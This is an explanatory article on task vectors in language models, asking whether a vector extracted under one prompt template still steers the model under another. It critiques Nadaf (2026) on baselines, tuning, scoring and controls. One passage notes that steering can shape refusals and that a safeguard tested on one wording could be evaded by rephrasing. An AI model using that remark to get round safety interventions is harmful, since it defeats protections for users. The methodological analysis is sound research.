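# What Predicts Whether a Task Vector Works Under a Different Prompt Template

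## Task vectors, prompt templates and the question of transfer

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a language model's internal activations while the model performs a task. When they add it to the activations on a new prompt, the model tends to perform the task again, even if nothing in the new prompt calls for it. Two groups described such vectors independently in 2023. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) took the name from earlier work on directions in a model's weights. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) used the term "function vector", as do many later papers.

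A task vector is extracted from prompts with a particular wording. Under a different wording, the same vector may work just as well, half as well, or not at all, and researchers don't yet know why. In tests so far, transfer has been poorly predicted by whether the two wordings yield vectors pointing in the same direction, though that is the most natural guess. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks with one-word answers.

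### Demonstrations and templates

A model given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will very likely continue with "dirty", although no instruction mentions opposites. The completed pairs are *in-context demonstrations*, and the last word is the *query*. The ability to pick up a task from demonstrations, without any change to the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. Removing the demonstrations leaves only "clean →", a *zero-shot* prompt that a model could reasonably continue with almost anything.

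A *prompt template* is the fixed wording around the input. The arrow is about as bare as a template gets. For a study of how vectors carry over between wordings, Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight templates for antonyms in four styles, with {X} marking the place of the query:

| Style | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The opposite of {X} is | {X} has the opposite meaning of |
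| Symbolic | antonym({X}) = | opposite: {X} → |
| Question | What is the antonym of {X}? | What word means the opposite of {X}? |
| Formal | Antonym relation: {X} maps to | Given the word {X}, the antonym is |

All eight pose the same task, but they end in six different ways: "is", "of", "to", an equals sign, an arrow and a question mark. The ending matters because both standard methods read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and steering usually adds the vector there too. The templates also all name the task in words, as in "antonym(clean) =", so a zero-shot prompt in Nadaf's experiments gives the model more information than one like "clean →" in the work of Hendel and colleagues.

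*Chat templates* are the extra tokens that mark where the user's text begins and ends in an instruction-tuned model, and they are different from prompt templates. The two can interact. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of chat-template tokens varies between models, which can shift the best position for extracting a vector.

### Inside the model

A transformer, the architecture behind all these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream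 is just the sum of the original token embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote. Todd and colleagues put it this way for the last token of the prompt:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. The terms $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of the layer's *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another. In the antonym prompt, what the model computes from "hot → cold" can affect the prediction after "clean →" only if some head carries it forward.

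Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two independent parts. The attention pattern determines which positions the head reads from, and a separate set of weights determines what it reads from them and how it writes that to the residual stream. Changing the template could alter either part without altering the other.

### The mean-difference vector

The simpler recipe compares two averages of the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer:

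$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \text{ with demonstrations}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \text{ without demonstrations})$$

Nadaf uses 15 correct demonstrations for the first average and 15 zero-shot prompts for the second, and computes a separate vector for each template and layer. The method comes from work on steering general behaviours, where it is called contrastive activation addition.

Averaging reduces the influence of particular words, such as "hot" or "clean". The subtraction then removes what the two kinds of prompt have in common, for instance that both end in "is". It does not isolate the task, because demonstrations also lengthen the prompt, repeat the template's wording and show what an answer looks like (a single English word, say), and the difference can include all of these effects.

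Todd and colleagues started with an even cruder vector, the average activation over prompts with demonstrations, with nothing subtracted. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the model produced the right antonym for 24.3% of zero-shot queries. This showed that the activation contained some information about the task, and they then looked for a vector that isolated that information better.

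### The head-sum vector

Their second recipe keeps only the outputs of heads that *activation patching* shows to matter. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run to see what changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) explains it with antonyms. The clean prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". The corrupted prompt, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", pairs the same answers with unrelated inputs, so the model has no rule to infer. If pasting a head's output from clean runs into the corrupted run makes "Dirty" more likely, the head carries some information about the task.

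Todd and colleagues turn this into a ranking of all heads in the model.

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts for task $t$ that the model answers correctly. Call the average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Run the model on a prompt $\tilde p$ whose demonstrations have shuffled answers, paste in the average for one head, and record how far the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

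$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

3. Average this causal indirect effect over prompts and over tasks, and keep the highest-scoring heads as a set $\mathcal A$.
4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task at hand:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The heads' outputs can be summed because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so all the outputs are in the same space. Since the ranking averages over tasks, the same heads are used for antonyms and for capital cities, and only their average outputs differ. The set is small, with 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, 20 heads in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In GPT-J, these heads attend mostly to the demonstrated answers, which in the example would be "cold" and "small".

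Across six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5% of zero-shot queries correctly on its own, 9.5% with the plain average and 57.5% with the head-sum vector. These figures count only queries that the model can answer after ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The experiment did not include the mean-difference vector, so it doesn't show how the head-sum vector compares with it.

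### Adding the vector back

*Steering* means adding the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is added. At 0 the vector has no effect, at 1 it is added at the size it had when extracted, and at a large enough value it overwhelms everything else in the stream. Nadaf tries eight values from 0.5 to 5, then searches more finely around the best one. The exact value may not matter much, since *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), which adds vectors in a similar way, reports that success is fairly insensitive to $\alpha$ until the values become extreme.

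The layer $\ell$ at which the vector is added determines how much computation follows. Todd and colleagues add theirs at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, about a third of the way up, and find that the effect falls off sharply in late layers. They take this as evidence that the vector does not push directly towards an answer, since a direct push should also work in late layers. Later layers seem to have to process the vector nonlinearly. But in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found that adding vectors a third of the way up worked badly for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in their experiments on instructions and demonstrations.

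Token position is a third choice that is easy to overlook. Hendel and colleagues gave models demonstrations of one task and overwrote the activation at the final arrow with the vector for another. On three pairs of tasks, the models then performed the inserted task instead, with 77% to 95% accuracy. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a small preprint on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, Cheng and Zhang (2026) overwrote the activation at the last demonstration token or the first query token. This did not make the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The two studies also used different models and tasks, but position is the most likely reason their results differ, because overwriting an activation in the middle of a prompt leaves intact demonstrations that the final token can still draw on.

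### Two ways to inspect a vector

Suppose one vector comes from "The opposite of {X} is" and another from "antonym({X}) =". The usual measure of how alike they are is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on length, which is convenient here because $\alpha$ rescales the vector anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 means that the vectors are related.

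*Vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens, is applied to one vector at a time. A model's output matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a task vector by the same matrix, usually after applying the model's final normalisation step, shows which tokens the vector promotes. For Todd and colleagues' antonym vector, these include "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which relate to the idea of opposition more than they resemble a list of answers. The highest-scoring tokens for their capital-city vector are answers, with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top.

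### The early claims of portability

Both 2023 papers presented their vectors as representations of the task itself. Each offered evidence that its vectors did not depend on the prompts they came from, but the two papers' evidence covers different things.

Hendel and colleagues fed the model demonstrations plus a dummy query, took the activation at the arrow after a middle layer, and pasted it over the activation at the arrow in a prompt that held only the real query. On 18 tasks with single-token answers, this kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the same models reached with demonstrations in the prompt, against 10% to 20% with neither demonstrations nor vector. To test stability, they extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B with varying demonstrations and dummy queries, and the vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task. Because this test varied the examples rather than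 the template, it provides little evidence about whether a vector works under a different template.

Todd and colleagues built 20 more templates with different prefixes and separators and added their original vectors to GPT-J on each. Zero-shot accuracy over six tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, and accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers rose from 32.3% to 76.2%. They call this similar to performance with the original template. That is generous, since the original template reached 57.5% and 90.8%, and the zero-shot spread grew from under 2 percentage points to nearly 17. The larger spread probably means that some combinations worked well and others poorly, which the average conceals.

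The results on ordinary sentences are more striking. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word "x", it usually means" with the correct antonym 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3%. Even when the sentence introduced a *synonym* of the word, it gave the antonym 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4%. The scoring was lenient, since an antonym anywhere in the first five generated tokens counted. Still, a vector from a list of word pairs overrode the plain meaning of an English sentence. The vectors may also hold more than the task, because the one for translating English words into French sometimes made the model go on to translate the rest of the sentence.

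Some recent work, such as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), still describes function vectors as robust across prompt variations. Other recent work qualifies this claim. Opiełka and colleagues find that head-sum vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Nadaf, who varied the wording but kept the answers short and open-ended, finds that vectors that work at all mostly still work under the new wording. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* also reports that interventions largely succeed after a paraphrase, but at a lower rate. Averaging over prompts seems to reduce the drop, perhaps because it cancels the effects of phrasing specific to any one prompt.

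### The question

People use steering to change whether a model refuses a request or flatters its user, and an intervention tested on one wording is of little use if it fails on a paraphrase. Nadaf argues that an adversary can get around a safeguard that works for only one template just by rephrasing. Testing on several templates does not necessarily show that an intervention transfers between them. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) covers three layouts but extracts and evaluates under the same one each time, so it shows that the method works with each layout, but not whether anything extracted under one works under another.

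Let A be the source template, from which the task vector comes, and B the target template, under which someone wants to use it. The question is what one can know before running the steered model on B that predicts how well the vector from A will work there. Some candidate predictors need more preparation than others. The cosine between the vectors from A and B requires demonstrations in both templates, while the accuracy of A's vector on its own template requires nothing from B.

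The most obvious candidate is geometry, since if the vectors from templates A and B point the same way, one should be able to replace the other. The quality of the source vector may also matter, because a vector that barely works on its own template is unlikely to work on another. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that how distinctly a model encodes a task predicts how well it performs the task from demonstrations. Token statistics could explain transfer if the vector only raises the scores of certain words, and so works wherever those words are the right answers. If format features are responsible, the vector carries the layout of its source prompts along with the task, and transfer depends on whether A and B require the same language, answer type and punctuation. Transfer may also depend on attention heads, because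 different ways of posing a task can engage different ones. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations shared only 4 of their top 20 heads in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

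## How to measure transfer between templates

You can measure transfer by steering prompts in template B with a vector from template A and counting the right answers. Deciding what to compare that count with is harder. Nadaf's study is a good example because it gives enough numbers to check how much each decision matters.

Nadaf's paper also has a single author. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists it for 2026, but the title and abstract in the listing don't show whether it is a main-conference or workshop paper. Workshops usually review papers less strictly.

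### The design

Nadaf's 12 tasks cover word relations (antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms, or category words, such as "animal" for "dog"), facts (capitals, Spanish translations, the colours of objects), grammar (past tense, plurals) and spelling (capitalising a word, giving its first letter, reversing it). The last task is to rewrite a phrase with the opposite sentiment. Each task has 60 to 95 input-answer pairs and eight templates, two in each of the four styles. No two tasks share a template. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

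For each task and template, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take 15 inputs. Write each one as a prompt with five demonstrations in the same template, and again as a bare prompt with none.
2. From the two sets of prompts, compute one mean-difference vector at each layer studied.
3. Add the vector on 50 bare prompts in the same template. The share of right answers is the in-template accuracy.
4. Add the same vector on 50 bare prompts in each of the other seven templates. This gives the cross-template accuracies.

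Eight source templates with seven targets each make 56 directed pairs per task, since A to B and B to A are separate tests. This gives 672 pairs per model and 4,032 in all. The pairs are not independent, because the 56 pairs for each task all come from the same eight templates.

Nadaf is inconsistent about the second set of prompts in step 1. The text beside the formula mentions incorrect demonstrations, while the appendix on how the prompts were built specifies bare prompts. Subtracting prompts with incorrect demonstrations would remove most of the answer format from the vector, while subtracting bare prompts leaves it in. Nadaf probably used bare prompts, since the appendix is the more detailed account.

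The main strength of the design is that it tests every pair of templates in both directions. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 other templates, but took every vector from one default template, with "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the answer. With a single source, a failure could mean that the vector is weak or that the target is difficult. Testing all 56 pairs helps separate these causes, because it shows whether the same vector fails on most targets and whether most other vectors fail on the same target. Todd and colleagues averaged over far more text, 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, so their vectors should contain less noise than Nadaf's. Nadaf writes that earlier work tested such vectors almost only on the prompts they came from, which understates how widely Todd and colleagues tested theirs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*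 (2024) had also examined how vectors from the mean-difference method generalise out of distribution.

A new study should keep extraction inputs separate from test inputs. Nadaf's sentiment task has only 60 pairs, so its 15 extraction inputs and 50 test items must overlap. The overlap probably changes little, since the vector averages over many words, but it is easy to avoid.

### What raw accuracy leaves out

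On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors score 0.738 on their own templates and 0.744 on the others. Past-tense vectors drop from 0.892 to 0.793, and English-to-Spanish vectors from 0.833 to 0.656. The average drop across tasks that pass a minimum threshold is between 0.02 and 0.06 on all six models. Nadaf concludes that transfer "barely degrades".

Every target template already names the task, so even with no vector, the same model gives the right antonym 46% of the time, the right past tense 50% and the right Spanish word 56%. A vector that did nothing would therefore score 0.56 on Spanish translation. On average, it would also score the same within templates as across them, so it would appear to transfer perfectly.

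One correction is to measure how far steering moves the model from its unsteered accuracy towards the accuracy it reaches with demonstrations in the prompt:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{five-shot} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

A gain of 0 means the vector added nothing to the template's own accuracy, and a gain of 1 means it worked as well as five demonstrations. For antonyms, the cross-template gain is (0.744 − 0.46) / (0.76 − 0.46) = 0.95. For past tense, it is (0.793 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50) = 0.64. Past tense has the higher raw accuracy, but the antonym vectors recover a much larger share of the improvement from demonstrations.

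The table applies the formula to the nine tasks for which Nadaf gives cross-template accuracy on this model.

| Task | Zero-shot | Five-shot | In-template | Cross-template | In-template gain | Cross-template gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
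| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Capital city | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Object colour | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Capitalise | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 2.08 | 1.89 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The correction changes the result for Spanish translation the most. Its vectors keep 79% of their raw accuracy under a new template, but their gain falls from 0.91 to 0.32, a loss of about two thirds. "Barely degrades" is therefore a fair description of antonyms, plurals and object colours, but not of Spanish translation. The correction also makes the result for object colours look stronger, because their cross-template accuracy of 0.365 compares with a starting accuracy of 0.03 and only 0.49 with demonstrations.

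The same problem affects any analysis that tries to predict raw cross-template accuracy, including Nadaf's, which found that cosine similarity hardly predicts it. Part of the variation in that accuracy reflects how well the model does with no vector.

The gain treats five-shot accuracy as a ceiling, which is sometimes wrong. For first letters, zero-shot and five-shot accuracy differ by only 0.09, so a modest improvement gives a gain of almost 2. On the base version of Gemma-2-9B, in-template steering raises accuracy on object colours from 0.09 to 0.522, while five-shot accuracy is only 0.12, so the gain is about 14. On the instruction-tuned version, five-shot accuracy for first letters (0.15) is below zero-shot accuracy (0.41), so the gain is negative even though steering raises accuracy to 0.748. In such cases, it is better to report the difference between steered and zero-shot accuracy.

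A small gap between the zero-shot and five-shot baselines also magnifies noise. An accuracy of 0.75 on 50 items has a standard error of about 0.06. For antonyms, where the gap is 0.30, an error of that size in the steered accuracy changes the gain by 0.20. The averages over 56 pairs should be steadier, but measuring the gain reliably for one pair of templates requires more test items. It also requires the zero-shot and five-shot accuracy of that pair's target template. A baseline averaged over templates is only appropriate for the average over all pairs, in which each template is the target seven times.

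### Choosing the layer and strength

Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all the layers and strengths tried. The compute budget lists 1,536 vectors and about 98,000 steering settings per model. Those numbers are consistent with trying 16 layers and eight strengths for every combination of source and target template. If so, each reported accuracy is the best of 128 attempts on 50 items.

Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 128 settings had a true accuracy of 0.50 and their errors were independent, the best one would score about 0.68 on average. The real inflation must be smaller, because every setting uses the same test items and neighbouring layers behave similarly. But the zero-shot and five-shot baselines are not selected this way, so any inflation makes the vector look better by comparison.

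It also matters which template is used to choose the layer and strength. Nadaf reports cross-template accuracy "at the best layer" and strength, which could mean the best for the source template, A, or the best for each pair of templates. Choosing them for each pair requires knowing the right answers under the target template, B, and shows only that *some* setting works there. Someone who has tuned a vector on A and wants to use it on B needs to know whether the setting from A still works.

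A held-out set solves both problems. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) chooses the best layer on at most 50 queries per task and tests on the rest. A transfer study could choose the layer and strength on template A, then test them unchanged on template B with words that weren't used to choose them.

A wide search does not guarantee success, though. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of task vector on 11 tasks as part of a study of up to 36 models from 14 families. For head-sum vectors, the search covered all layers, eight numbers of heads and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. Many models still showed no improvement, and some got worse. Nadaf's high accuracies are therefore unlikely to come from the search alone, but they cover only six models from three families, which is weak evidence that other models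 would do as well.

### Deciding which vectors work

Testing a vector on other templates reveals little about transfer if the vector fails on its own template, so studies need a minimum in-template accuracy. Nadaf requires a task's in-template accuracy, averaged over its eight templates, to exceed 0.10. However, this threshold doesn't account for zero-shot accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B Base, six of the 12 tasks have a zero-shot accuracy above 0.10, so a vector with no effect would pass for all six.

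The threshold can also exclude vectors that work. Hypernyms fail on this model with an accuracy of 0.085, but five demonstrations reach only 0.09, so the vectors do nearly as well as the demonstrations. Because Nadaf's rule averages over templates, it excludes the vector from "hypernym({X}) =" along with the other seven, even though that vector's in-template accuracy is 0.40. Antonyms pass easily, although the vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reaches only 0.10 on its own template.

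The exact threshold matters less, because no task on Llama-3.1-8B Base falls between 0.085 and 0.357, so any threshold in that range would select the same tasks. Nadaf adopted the threshold after several predictions about task difficulty had failed, which might otherwise raise a suspicion of tuning. A better rule would require each source vector to beat the zero-shot baseline by more than chance would explain, and would exclude tasks that the model can't do even with demonstrations.

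### Scoring the answers

For every task except capitalisation, Nadaf counts an output as correct if it contains the expected answer anywhere. The model can usually generate up to five tokens, but the limit is three for first letters and ten for sentiment. This lenient scoring is reasonable when an unsteered model writes "the word cold" and a steered one writes "cold". Exact matching would mark the first answer wrong, so making the model terser would count as an improvement from the vector.

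Substring matching fails when the answer is very short. Nadaf has a separate case-sensitive rule for capitalisation, which suggests that case is ignored on other tasks. If so, a model asked for the first letter of "apple" is marked correct for repeating "apple", or for giving any other word that contains an "a". This may partly explain the strange baselines on this task, where demonstrations lower the accuracy of instruction-tuned Gemma from 0.41 to 0.15. Researchers studying transfer should report both substring and exact-match scores, and read a sample of outputs wherever the two differ.

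Even with perfect scoring, the results would cover only short answers. Nadaf chose answers identifiable from the model's first token, so the experiment mostly tests whether steering gets one token right. It doesn't show whether a vector keeps working over a paragraph, or whether it damages the rest of a longer response.

### Control vectors

Subtracting the zero-shot baseline accounts for the model's performance without a vector, but not for the performance it would reach with a different vector, which may be substantial on these tasks.

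On the capital-cities task, Llama-3.1-8B Base gives the right answer 8% of the time unsteered and 84% of the time after five demonstrations. The demonstrations are about other countries, so they don't contain the answer, and the template already names the task. The demonstrations may therefore mainly show the form of the answer, which is a city name straight after the prompt. A vector that only made the model answer immediately in one word might raise accuracy almost as much, and it would do so under all eight templates without encoding anything about capitals.

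Three control vectors can separate such effects from the task itself.

| Control | How to build it | What it has in common with the real vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task | Extract a vector as usual from a different task with similar answers | Demonstrations, answer format, prompt length | The vector only makes the model give a short answer |
| Random direction | Draw a random vector and rescale it to the same length | Size of the push | Any push of that size would help |
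| Shuffled labels | Extract from demonstrations whose answers have been reassigned at random | Wording, vocabulary, answer format | Seeing any demonstrations is enough, whether or not they follow the rule |

The first control matters most here, and the synonym vector is a good choice for antonyms because both tasks turn one English word into another. If the synonym vector improves answers to "The opposite of {X} is" as much as the antonym vector does, the template is supplying the task and the vector is supplying only the format. If the model starts to produce synonyms instead, the vector carries a task and can override the template's wording. Counting both antonyms and synonyms helps because the model may produce a mixture. The Spanish vector would be a poor control for antonyms because it could fail just by changing the language of the answer.

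Davidson and colleagues used similar comparisons for a different purpose, which was to find the heads that respond to a task. They needed prompts with no information about the task, and these included instructions for other tasks and ordinary texts matched in form. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests interventions on rules that the model has already mastered, and finds that apparent repairs to a model's reasoning are often just a bias towards certain labels. The equivalent test for task vectors would be to add the antonym vector to prompts for plurals that the model already answers correctly, and check which answers become wrong.

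A random control vector should match the task vector's length at every layer and strength. Nadaf's vectors have an average length of about 20 on Llama-3.1-8B Base and 283 on Gemma-2-9B Base, so a single fixed length would not suit both models. The random vector should also go through the same search over settings as the real one, to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the search. A random direction may have an effect of its own. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector could work nearly as well as the vector itself, though they studied traits, and one-word tasks may behave differently.

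The shuffled-label control is the closest to the real vector and the hardest to interpret. "The opposite of hot is small" is a bad demonstration of antonyms, but the model may still recover the task from the word "opposite". Even in the bare format of Todd and colleagues, which has no such cue, GPT-J answered many queries correctly after demonstrations with shuffled answers. If the shuffled vector fails, the correct pairing of inputs and answers was essential, but if it works, it may be carrying either the format or the task.

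Nadaf ran none of these controls on the steering vectors in the main experiments or the last appendices. The appendices use shuffled labels to check a *probe*, a small network trained to read answers from the model's activations. Permutation tests shuffle the match between cosine similarity and accuracy, and the patching experiment swaps in vectors from other templates for the same task. Nadaf's "negative controls" are tasks that were expected to fail. One of them, capitalisation, reached 0.413 on Llama-3.1-8B Base, although the prediction was at most 0.05.

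*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier work on activation steering included both random directions and off-target tests. The missing comparison with another task would take little extra compute, because Nadaf has already extracted vectors for all 12 tasks. With the layer and strength fixed in advance, testing one task's eight vectors on another's eight templates takes 64 runs of 50 prompts per model. Until someone does this, the 4,032 pairs show that something useful carries over between templates, but not how much of that is specific to the task.

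## Testing whether geometry predicts transfer

For mean-difference vectors, the expectation that aligned vectors can replace each other has an exact form. The vector $v_B$ from the target template is the average step from its bare prompts to its prompts with demonstrations. Adding the source template's vector $v_A$ to the bare prompts covers part of that step, and even at the best strength some of the distance usually remains:

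$$\frac{\min_\alpha \lVert v_B - \alpha v_A \rVert}{\lVert v_B \rVert} = \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(v_A, v_B)}$$

Cosine similarity measures how close A's vector can bring the average prompt in B to where demonstrations would have put it. At a cosine of 1, none of the distance remains. At 0.9, 44% remains, at 0.8 it is 60%, and at 0.1 it is more than 99%.

Even if the task vectors from templates A and B are similar, the model may not answer correctly when A's vector is used on B. The remaining difference between the vectors may be irrelevant to the task, or it may be the only part that matters. Even a cosine of 1 only means that A's vector works on B as well as B's own vector does, so if B's own vector fails there, A's should fail too.

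### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Suppose that every task vector consists of two parts at right angles to each other. A task part of length 1 encodes what to do, and a format part of length 3 encodes the layout of the prompt and the type of answer. The whole vector then has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = \sqrt{10}$. Suppose also that different tasks have task parts at right angles, and different formats have format parts at right angles. For two vectors with task parts $t_u, t_v$ and format parts $f_u, f_v$,

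$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{t_u \cdot t_v + f_u \cdot f_v}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}$$

Two antonym vectors from different formats share only the task part, so their cosine is (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1. An antonym vector and a synonym vector from the same format share only the format part, so their cosine is (0 + 9) / 10 = 0.9. If the model's later layers respond only to the task part, the two antonym vectors are interchangeable, but the synonym vector can't replace the antonym vector from the same format, despite their higher cosine.

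A vector that contains no task information can have an even higher cosine similarity. If extraction fails and leaves only the format part, the resulting vector has a cosine of 9 / (3√10) = 0.95 with a working antonym vector from the same format. Two failed vectors of this kind from the same format have a cosine of 1.

These numbers depend on the format part being three times as long as the task part. If the task part were three times as long instead, the two antonym vectors would have a cosine of 0.9, and cosine would predict transfer well. Cosine gives every direction equal weight, but the model's later layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. How well cosine predicts transfer therefore depends on how much of a vector's length lies in directions that matter for the task, which Nadaf did not measure.

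There is also some evidence that vectors with low cosines can have the same effect. Nadaf cites a 2024 post by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal steering vectors that all made a model write code. The vectors may share a small component that produces this behaviour, since vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.01 can have a common component a tenth of their length. Or the model may have many separate directions that produce it. In both cases, a low cosine is poor evidence that a vector won't transfer.

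### A misleading negative correlation

Nadaf first studied transfer in a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B with three tasks: antonyms, capitalisation and rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. Each task had eight templates. Across all pairs of templates on the base version of the model, the correlation between cosine similarity and cross-template accuracy was r = -0.572. (Pearson's r runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) Taken at face value, this means that the more alike two vectors are, the worse they transfer.

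The explanation lies in the per-task figures, which appear only in a post Nadaf submitted to LessWrong. The forum's moderators rejected the post, citing a rule against text written or edited with language models and a high bar for new users. The figures have therefore had no outside review, although Nadaf's later paper repeats the pooled correlation and the explanation for it.

According to the post, in-template accuracy on the base model was 0.573 for the antonym vectors, 0.021 for the sentiment vectors and 0.000 for the capitalisation vectors. The vectors for the two failing tasks happened to be more similar across templates than the antonym vectors were. Of the 438 pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 0.40, 428 came from the failing tasks.

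A made-up example shows how this produces a negative correlation. Suppose a working task has two pairs of templates, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.5 and accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9. A failing task also has two pairs, with cosines of 0.7 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0 and 0.2. In each task, the pair with the higher cosine transfers better. But across all four pairs the correlation is -0.74, because the failing task has higher cosines and lower accuracies. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which combining groups reverses a trend that holds within each of them.

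The reversal is possible because the covariance of cosine $c$ and accuracy $a$, which determines the sign of the correlation, is the sum of two terms:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c, a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(c, a \mid \text{task})]}_{\text{within tasks}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{task}],\, \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{task}])}_{\text{between tasks}}$$

In the example, the within-task term is +0.01 and the between-task term is -0.07. Only the within-task term is relevant to whether cosine helps choose between templates for a given task. The between-task term compares task averages, so with three tasks it is based on three points.

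The pilot's results for the instruction-tuned model fit the definition of the paradox. The pooled correlation was -0.361, while the correlations within tasks were 0.263 for antonyms, 0.010 for capitalisation and 0.066 for sentiment. The base model's results fit less well, with correlations of -0.152 for antonyms, -0.099 for capitalisation and 0.253 for sentiment. Two of these three are still weakly negative, which contradicts the post's claim that the trend reverses within every meaningful subgroup. Even so, pooling explains most of the -0.572.

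Nadaf suggests that the failed vectors were so similar because they contained mostly formatting, which varied less across templates than the task signal did. This explanation fits the case of a vector with no task part, but the post includes no test of it. Nadaf also argues that capitalisation failed because it changes characters, while transformers process tokens. But capitalisation vectors worked on the same base model in the later study, which used new templates, so this argument looks wrong.

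### The correlation across twelve tasks

With 12 tasks, the strong negative correlation disappears. The pooled r ranges from -0.20 on Mistral Base to +0.13 on Gemma Instruct. The table gives the correlations within each task for the five models where Nadaf lists them. The last row is the average of the 12 squared correlations, calculated before rounding. A squared correlation is the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on cosine explains.

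| Task | Llama Base | Gemma Base | Gemma Instruct | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Synonym | -0.01 | 0.01 | -0.11 | 0.07 | -0.02 |
| Hypernym | -0.51 | 0.04 | 0.01 | -0.46 | 0.07 |
| Capital city | 0.05 | -0.27 | -0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| English to Spanish | -0.12 | -0.08 | 0.00 | -0.03 | 0.04 |
| Object colour | 0.28 | -0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
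| Past tense | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Plural | 0.25 | -0.15 | -0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Capitalise | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| First letter | -0.35 | -0.03 | 0.12 | -0.29 | -0.12 |
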